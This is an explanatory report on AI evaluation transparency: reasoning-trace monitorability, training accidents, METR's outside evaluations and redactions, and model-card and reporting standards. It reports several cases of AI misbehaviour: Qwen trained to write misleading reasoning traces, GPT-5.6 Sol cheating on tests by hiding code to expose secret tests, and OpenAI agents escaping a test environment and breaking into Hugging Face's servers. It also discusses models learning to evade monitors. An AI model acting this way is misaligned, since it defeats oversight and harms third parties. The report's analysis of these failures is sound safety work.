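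The experiment shows that models can compute without leaving a readable trace, but not that they can plan a complicated deception that way. The tasks were artificial, and the gains were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning. Attempts to strengthen the ability through training mostly failed.

A trace can be useful without recording everything. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that multiplies two long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can supply that fact itself can still follow the trace. An omission matters only if the missing part would have changed the monitor's conclusion.

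The experiments suggest that a reasoning trace is most likely to omit influences that take the model little work to act on, such as a hint or a user's opinion. These influences were the hardest to see in the hint study and OpenAI's sycophancy test. Traces should reveal a good deal about difficult tasks, because models need to write out long calculations and plans. A published trace that mentions cheating would therefore be good evidence that the model cheated, but one that doesn't mention it would be much weaker evidence that the model was honest. Publishing traces would help evaluators, but it would not establish why a model answered as it did.

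### Did training reward or penalise the trace?

The value of a trace also depends on how the developer trained the model. If training penalises references to cheating in the trace, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and leave out the references. Someone reading the trace may not be able to tell which happened.

In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen for answering correctly while writing reasoning traces that would mislead a weaker model. Qwen learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then reason badly towards a wrong conclusion. It still gave the right final answer. A developer that wanted to publish traces without helping its rivals might train its models this way, and the traces would then mislead evaluators too.

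Developers have been inconsistent about disclosing such training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a section on the faithfulness of reasoning but did not say whether training had acted on the traces. Its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, released soon afterwards, did say. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI aims to avoid applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to traces. This leaves room for weak or indirect pressure, but it is a public commitment people can hold the company to. They also promised that future system cards for OpenAI's leading reasoning models would include monitorability results as long as monitoring remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. They added such results to the cards of several older models, including o3 and GPT-5.

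Companies do not always follow their own policies. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several failures that Anthropic disclosed. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the company accidentally exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function, the program that scores the model's attempts. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had also affected Opus 4.6.

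How much the exposure affected the traces depends on what the reward function scored. A program that scored only the correctness of the final result might have changed them very little. But the errors make it harder to know, when a trace from one of these models shows no misbehaviour, whether the model actually behaved well.

OpenAI reported similar accidents in May 2026, in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accidents would otherwise have caused. That figure is one reviewer's judgement rather than a measurement, but even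 a rough outside judgement was possible only because OpenAI disclosed the accidents.

Both companies deserve credit for reporting mistakes that outsiders had little chance of finding. Their reports also show that a developer can disclose what share of the traces was exposed to its reward function without publishing any traces, so fear of copying doesn't justify omitting that figure.

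## What outside evaluators learn when companies let them in

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their training accidents themselves, so readers have mostly had to take the companies' word for what happened. An outside evaluator with access to a company's models, records and staff can check more than readers can, but usually has to keep part of what it learns secret.

The best-documented evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities. It lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it worked with the developer on 12. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR accepts no payment for this work, but companies give it free access to their models.

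### What a confidentiality agreement allows

An evaluator normally signs a non-disclosure agreement, which lets it use the company's confidential information but not publish that information without consent. The company decides what to share and often reads the report before anyone else. Some agreements let the company remove only confidential facts from the report, while others also let it block any conclusion based on those facts.

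It matters to readers whether evaluators can disclose that a company removed something important from a report. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models and find a serious problem in 20, always by using secret information. If the companies remove half of those findings from the published reports, the public sees 90 clean reports, ten of which conceal a problem. If evaluators are allowed to disclose the removals, readers know which ten to distrust.

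### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level specifies how evaluators can examine the model and how much information they get about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send queries and read the outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces | The developer's standing instructions to the model; brief assurances about internal tests | A minor update or a low-risk model |
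| 2 | Also see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further on chosen data | Test methods, sample sizes and margins of error | A large jump in ability |
| 3 | See all the internal calculations and control the further training more fully | Complete internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

At the second level, evaluators can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who can only send queries have about a 10% chance of seeing that answer in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Evaluators who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear, though only for wordings they think to check. At the third level, they can also search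 the model's internal activity for abilities that never show up in its answers.

Deeper access is riskier for the company. Outsiders can use a model's output probabilities to work out parts of its design, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access logs and on-site reading rooms, can probably contain these risks.

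Evaluators also need time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that failed.

### From assurances to documents

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to the model and answered a checklist of assurances about matters METR could not test for itself. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A statement like this reveals no trade secrets, and a company caught making a false one would be embarrassed. But an evaluator given only the statement cannot see the results behind it, so the assurance is only as reliable as the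 company's own tests and its honesty about them.

METR relied less on assurances when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, because it could read documents that the public could not. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could check whether the redactions made the public version misleading.

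A reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion while rejecting its argument. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the small sample and framing of a survey about the model's use inside Anthropic, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the report on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

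For the May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning traces and review non-public evidence about whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company. METR's summary, reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, describes six key findings on the means, motive and opportunity for such harm. METR also wrote a private report for each company, and the company then had a say over the non-public evidence.

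This arrangement let METR investigate the same subject at four rival companies that would not have shown each other their evidence. But each company decided for itself what to disclose, so the public evidence may be more complete for some than for others, and a company may look safer in the report only because it approved less evidence for release.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, METR received the finished model, a "railfree" version, a guide to OpenAI's own agent harness and updated answers to a questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report*. It could also read the raw reasoning traces, which may reveal cheating that isn't visible in an answer. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, even raw traces count as first-level access to the model, because they are text the model produces, not a view of its internal calculations.

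METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to expose the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts.

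| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest of the three estimates for this model is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

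Even after reading the traces, METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. Monitoring that could catch cheating and attempts to hide it would probably also catch worse behaviour. But METR warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection. Evaluators cannot determine whether it has from a test before release; they need deep access to the company's internal systems.

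OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

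In September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, half the period given in the EU code. Because METR's judgement rests mainly on Anthropic's own results, it does little to confirm them.

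### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its most ambitious investigation, which ran from August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require redactions.

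METR studied Anthropic's internal records and held about 15 interviews. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to try the company's unreleased models. METR therefore knew far more about Anthropic than the evaluators of GPT-5.6 Sol knew about OpenAI, but it could test less. A single scale from one to three might wrongly suggest that access to company information and access to models always increase together.

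In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

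Part of the case came from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, which it could date by when they became available to most employees. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

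The companies' unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could make that argument, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted material included forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies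 how to go faster.

The access also showed that Anthropic had told the public less than it believed. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

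The public sentence was consistent with the 1.97 estimate but did not tell readers how close it was to two. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The private wording and the 1.97 figure are now public, so secrecy was a poor reason for leaving them out in August.

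### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how uncertain the rules for such conversations can be. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company accused them of violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

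Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

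OpenAI denied this, saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more detail about the alleged violations, and Korbak said he had received none. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers disclosed something they should have protected or did what their jobs required.

The researchers feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who do not know what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say less, and the evaluator may never notice what is missing. A company could reduce this risk without revealing anything about its models by publishing its rules on what staff may tell an approved evaluator.

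### Access, evidence and secrecy

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how outside access to AI companies can produce useful results. METR's work supports the title's claim. METR had raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol but still could not produce a reliable time horizon. At Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

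Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should therefore investigate open questions as scientists do. With the evidence published, readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

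Cotra expects publication to help companies copy each other's safety practices, which rivals find hard to share privately. It would also bring in outside scientists, who could be harmed by a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from faster development. Publication would also expose weak evaluators, so a company could not easily get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra accepts some redactions. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out the prompts and code.

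Anthropic argues for confidentiality because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses. A company might also refuse access altogether if it expected everything it shared to become public. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but preferred a redacted report to none.

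The disagreement is sharpest over what rivals should learn. Cotra wants competitors to copy what they read, while Anthropic made its redactions to prevent copying. Each position makes sense for a different kind of evidence. Every company that adopts a better way of monitoring AI agents becomes safer, but if a method for speeding up AI research spreads, rivals may build dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason to hide such a method as well as a commercial one.

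That argument is stronger for withholding instructions than for withholding results. A rival could learn from the 1.97 figure roughly how fast Anthropic is moving, but not how to catch up. Anthropic also decides which category each item belongs to, and once the text is removed, readers cannot tell whether the company was protecting the public or its business. One answer is to let someone else read the full version, and Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena it.

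### How to read a report with its key evidence removed

The evidence that remains in the November assessment includes the alternative analyses of benchmark scores, which gave an acceleration between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's overall judgement allowed for anything from about 1.3 to 3. These ranges are nearly the same width, though one comes from calculations and the other is a judgement, so the hidden evidence apparently did not make METR much more certain about the size of the acceleration.

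As Brinsa notes, METR used some of the hidden evidence to weigh competing explanations for the acceleration. Readers therefore have to rely more on trust for the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration than for the estimate that progress has doubled. They have even less evidence for judging whether the acceleration will continue, because Anthropic removed the forecasts and the details of bottlenecks.

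Mowshowitz infers that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. That is possible, but a redaction alone does not show whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken the case. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason not to assume it was decisive.

METR took no money from Anthropic, but it depends on companies for access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR's criticism therefore deserves more weight than its praise. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

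A company can also limit an investigation before there is anything to redact. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the report contains no blacked-out finding, and readers know about the dropped check only because METR mentioned it.

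## What a standard model card and evaluation report would contain

METR could have left the dropped check out of its report, and outsiders would not have noticed. A standard format makes omissions easier to spot, because readers can see which fields are empty. Researchers and regulators have drafted several formats since 2018, some for describing models and others for describing tests, results or the people who ran the tests. A complete account of one score needs parts of all of them.

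### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page document called a model card. The card's nine sections are model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions that may affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

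"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mainly called for developers to break results down by group, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a program that analyses faces is right for 95% of 900 younger people and 70% of 100 older people. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%, so an older user who saw only that figure would overestimate how well the program works for people their age.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, such as older women. They cited a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the women it hired were white, so neither total showed how it treated Black women.

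One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. It missed more smiles on men than on women, but its reports that older men were smiling were wrong unusually often. The card lists finding cheerful photos among the recommended uses and includes a warning against using the model to detect emotions. The other card covers two versions of a program that detects toxic comments. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Because results can change between versions, a developer needs to update the card with each release.

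This format suits a model with one narrow job. A smile detector gives one of two answers, and a few error rates describe its mistakes well. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, debug software and do many other tasks, so its developer cannot list every use. Its score on any one task can also depend on the prompt, the harness and the number of attempts. The 2019 template has room for these details but does not require them. Dhar and colleagues point out that it does not require developers to link each claimed ability to a benchmark, a prompt and a scoring rule, and that it has no dedicated section for safety tests.

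### STREAM, a standard for the most dangerous tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers cite these tests when they decide that a model is safe to release, so a vague report can conceal a serious risk. The team included researchers from METR and from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria in six categories.

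| Category | Criteria | What the report must include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would indicate it or rule it out, and a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the source of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and limits used to bring out the model's full ability |
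| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and details of the participants, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

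No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. A multiple-choice test with a human comparison has to meet 20. A test that another model grades, with no human comparison, has to meet 22.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, which earns half a point, and a fuller one, which earns a full point. For example, a developer gets half a point for reporting a margin of error and a full point for also reporting the number of runs behind it. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

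The sample text shows what full compliance looks like. A typical company report might compare a model with "experts" without further detail. The sample describes 15 experts with doctorates in relevant fields and between 4 and 28 years of experience, 13 of them based in the United States. They had eight hours, could use the internet but not AI, and earned $200 an hour plus bonuses. Their average score was 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, so a model that scored 70% would not clearly have beaten them.

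Another sample reports how an invented model's score changes with the effort put into testing it. The model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with a better harness. It reaches 63.7% when it also gets more computing power and the testers keep the best of five answers. A separate sample treats any score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. If that threshold applied to this model, a developer that published only the standard result would mislead readers by omitting a score above it.

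STREAM also requires developers to put all of this in one document. A human score in the paper that introduced the benchmark does not count unless the developer repeats it. This rule prevents some false comparisons. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed the biology benchmark ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions, which made it harder, so o3's score can't be directly compared with human scores on the original version.

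Some of the required details could help an attacker. A developer loses no points for leaving these out of the public report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that body. The developer can also black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. One sample replaces a 600-word laboratory protocol with a note giving its length and number of steps. This is a good compromise, but it works only if the outside body has the time and expertise to read what it receives and is free to report problems.

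STREAM's first version covers benchmarks but not uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without AI help. Uplift studies measure the real danger more directly, but McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on reporting them. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it thoroughly. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to use a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe.

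### Documenting the evaluator, the results and the test itself

Three other formats, all from 2025, cover more kinds of tests. They are Audit Cards (Staufer and colleagues), EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) and the format proposed in *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, all researchers at Meta).

| Format | What one document describes | What it adds | What readers need from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
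| Audit Cards | An audit and the people who ran it | The evaluators' expertise, access, selection and pay, and any independent review | Detailed settings for each kind of test |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many tests | The languages tested, the prompting method beside each score, and outside risk assessments | Margins of error and details of each benchmark |
| Eval Factsheets | One test, whichever models take it | The test's purpose, the source of its questions and answers, the type of judge, and known weaknesses | The results of any particular model |

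Audit Cards cover what companies most often leave out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving each report zero, one or two points for each type of information. Discussion of limitations averaged 1.30 points, while information about the evaluators' access averaged 0.35. Only seven reports covered access at all, and none did so fully. Information about how the evaluators were selected and paid averaged 0.15. Only three reports included any, so readers of the other 17 could not tell whether the evaluators had a financial incentive to be lenient.

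EvalCards are shorter and easier to scan, and Dhar and colleagues tried the format on real models. The card for a version of OLMo 2, an open model, lists nine capability results, each with its scoring rule and prompting method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 85.1% with eight worked examples in the prompt. The card for a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 lists 11 capability results, but six lack a scoring rule. The fields for safety tests and outside assessments are also empty. The empty fields matter less here because this is a base model, which other developers train further before the public uses it. Anyone can see the gaps on the card in a few seconds, but finding them in a long technical report takes much longer.

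A benchmark's creators can fill in an Eval Factsheet once, and every developer that uses the benchmark can link to it. Its 27 questions cover, among other things, the test's purpose. Bordes and colleagues explain that a test built to help engineers find faults quickly may be unsuitable for a regulator, who needs to know about rare but serious failures. They tried the format on three very different tests: ImageNet, which tests image recognition; HumanEval, which runs the code a model writes; and MT-Bench, which uses a language model as the judge.

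Linking to a factsheet saves work, but it conflicts with STREAM's single-document rule. For safety tests, including the details in the report seems worth the extra work, because a broken link or a changed benchmark could mislead someone making an important decision. For a table of 40 routine capability scores, links are probably enough.

### Which "MATH"?

Even a well-documented score can mislead if its label is vague. Evaluation Cards, a separate project from EvalCards, give every score a path with five levels. Reuel and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that GPT-5 "achieves 0.994 on MATH".

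| Level | Meaning | GPT-5 example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | The MATH family |
| Composite | A named collection of benchmarks, if the score belongs to one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path shows that the 99.4% is the share of correct answers on the advanced part of MATH-500, as used in Artificial Analysis's collection. If a rival reports 97% on "MATH" but took the algebra questions from a different version, readers cannot tell from the two scores which model is better at mathematics. Warnings are also attached to the path, so a warning about missing settings for one score does not apply to every result with the same benchmark name.

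The path identifies what the tester measured but not how. The prompt, temperature and harness need fields of their own.

Evaluation Cards can show researchers a record's missing fields and differences in settings, and show policymakers the same record as a plain sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations, and the policy specialists wanted this kind of summary because they had little time to interpret technical details. The cards don't give grades or set a pass mark.

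### The European Union's form

Developers can use the EU's *Model Documentation Form* to meet part of their legal duties. The form is in the transparency chapter of the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which dates from July 2025. Each item has boxes showing which of three audiences it is for: the AI Office (the EU body that oversees these models), national authorities, or downstream providers.

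| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release date, general architecture and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Training process and reasons for key design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of data, broad sources and processing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
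| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | No |
| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Giving the AI Office more precise figures than customers is a sensible answer to worries about trade secrets. For a model with 320 billion parameters, the AI Office would get the figure 3.2 × 10¹¹, while a customer would learn only that it has between 100 and 500 billion. If a developer cannot estimate its energy use because a supplier withheld the necessary information, it can enter "N/A" but should say what is missing.

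The audiences also receive the information at different times. According to the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, developers must give downstream providers the information meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office must request what it needs, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and national authorities must go through the AI Office. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Most free and open-source models are exempt.

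The code encourages developers to consider publishing the completed form, in whole or in part, but does not require them to publish any of it. Journalists, academics and rejected job applicants therefore have no right to see it.

The form also has no field for evaluation results, so a company could complete it without revealing any test scores. The closest item is a list of extra material that the developer makes available, which may include its evaluation code. That list is for the AI Office and downstream providers, but not national authorities.

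Separate EU rules cover evaluation scores, and they apply only to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires developers of these models to document their evaluation strategies in detail, "including evaluation results". The code covers this duty in Measure 10.1 of its safety and security chapter. The chapter also requires developers to complete a full risk assessment before release and report to the AI Office.

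This arrangement leaves out many models. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties. A downstream provider using a smaller model gets no test results from the form. It can request further information that it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days. The provider may get test results this way, but only if it knows to ask for them.

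### One claim, with and without its record

Suppose a company announces that its new model, Alder 2, "beats lawyers at reading contracts, with 90% on ClauseCheck". The model and the benchmark are fictional. A complete record, combining fields from several of these formats, might look like this.

| Field | Record |
|---|---|
| Path | Legal reasoning → no composite → ClauseCheck 1.1 → all questions → accuracy |
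| Model | The version of Alder 2 that customers receive, with its usual safeguards on; it refused no questions |
| Questions | All 400 questions in the benchmark, multiple choice, in English |
| Settings | Published prompt, no tools, temperature of 1, high reasoning effort, limit of 32,000 tokens |
| Attempts and scoring | Three attempts per question; a program compares the chosen letter with the answer key |
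| Result | First attempt: 324 correct (81%, 95% confidence interval 77% to 85%). At least one of three attempts: 360 correct (90%) |
| Breakdown | US law: 252 of 300 (84%). Other countries' law: 72 of 100 (72%) |
| Human comparison | 12 commercial lawyers, each with one attempt at 100 randomly chosen questions and no AI help: average 84% (95% confidence interval 80% to 88%) |
| Overlap check | 40 questions were in the training data: 38 correct (95%). The other 360: 286 correct (79%). The check would miss reworded questions |
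| Evaluator | The company's own staff. An outside firm, paid a fixed fee and free to publish, repeated the first-attempt test and got 80% |

Alder 2 did achieve the announced score, but the record shows that it got three attempts at each question while the lawyers got one, which undermines the comparison. On first attempts, the model scored 81% and the lawyers 84%. The model's margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / 400), or 3.8 percentage points, and the lawyers' is about as large, so the test does not show that either is better.

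Other fields matter more to particular readers. The 72% on foreign law matters most to a law firm in Paris, but it has a margin of error of nearly nine points because it rests on only 100 questions. A researcher worried about memorisation can see that removing the 40 overlapping questions lowers the score by less than two points. The outside firm's result makes it unlikely that the company misreported its own result, although any errors in the answer key would affect both tests.

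### Objections to standard forms

Companies can reasonably complain that a system card may cover dozens of tests, and that filling in 20 or more criteria for each would take time that safety teams could spend on testing. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria need only a few sentences, and they supply a three-page template. The recommended lengths for the written answers on the EU form add up to about 3,000 words, roughly a tenth of the length of the average system card in the collection by Campsie and colleagues.

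Collecting new evidence costs more than documenting existing evidence. The human comparison in the STREAM sample, with fifteen experts each working eight hours at $200 an hour, would cost $24,000 before bonuses. STREAM allows a developer to skip this comparison if it explains why and offers another way to interpret the score. A small company could, for example, show that its model does worse than a leading model on the same test. That seems fair, provided the company does not also claim that its model outperforms human experts.

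Software can produce part of this documentation. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual forms make teams repeat what they have already written in model cards, and that developers have not widely adopted such forms. Evaluation Cards instead import scores and settings from common testing programs. Their benchmark descriptions come from an existing tool that uses a language model to draft a card from the benchmark's papers and code, then checks the facts. Dhar and colleagues suggest that similar tools could draft model reports for staff to correct.

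Cards can be filled in automatically only with information that somebody recorded. Reuel and colleagues used this method, and most of their records still lacked basic settings. They also left out decisions that usually leave no public trace, such as trial runs and changes made during a test, because requiring these would discourage people from using the cards. But in the dispute over Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, readers needed to know about private trials. A better solution would be for testing software to save every run, including abandoned ones, and export the settings with the score. Staff would then need to add only what the software cannot record, such as who paid the evaluator.

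A harder problem is that a company can fill every field with statements that are true but unhelpful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards. STREAM is meant to prevent unhelpful answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, to satisfy the criterion on the answer key, a developer must describe the qualifications of the people who wrote the key and any checks on their work, not just give a general account of how it built the test.

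STREAM also requires developers to describe what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. Advance registration is difficult to fake because an outside body can compare the earlier statement with the final report. But some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a company has altered someone else's test, and readers may not know that this happened. A standard form makes false or missing claims easier to find, but someone with access still has to look for them.

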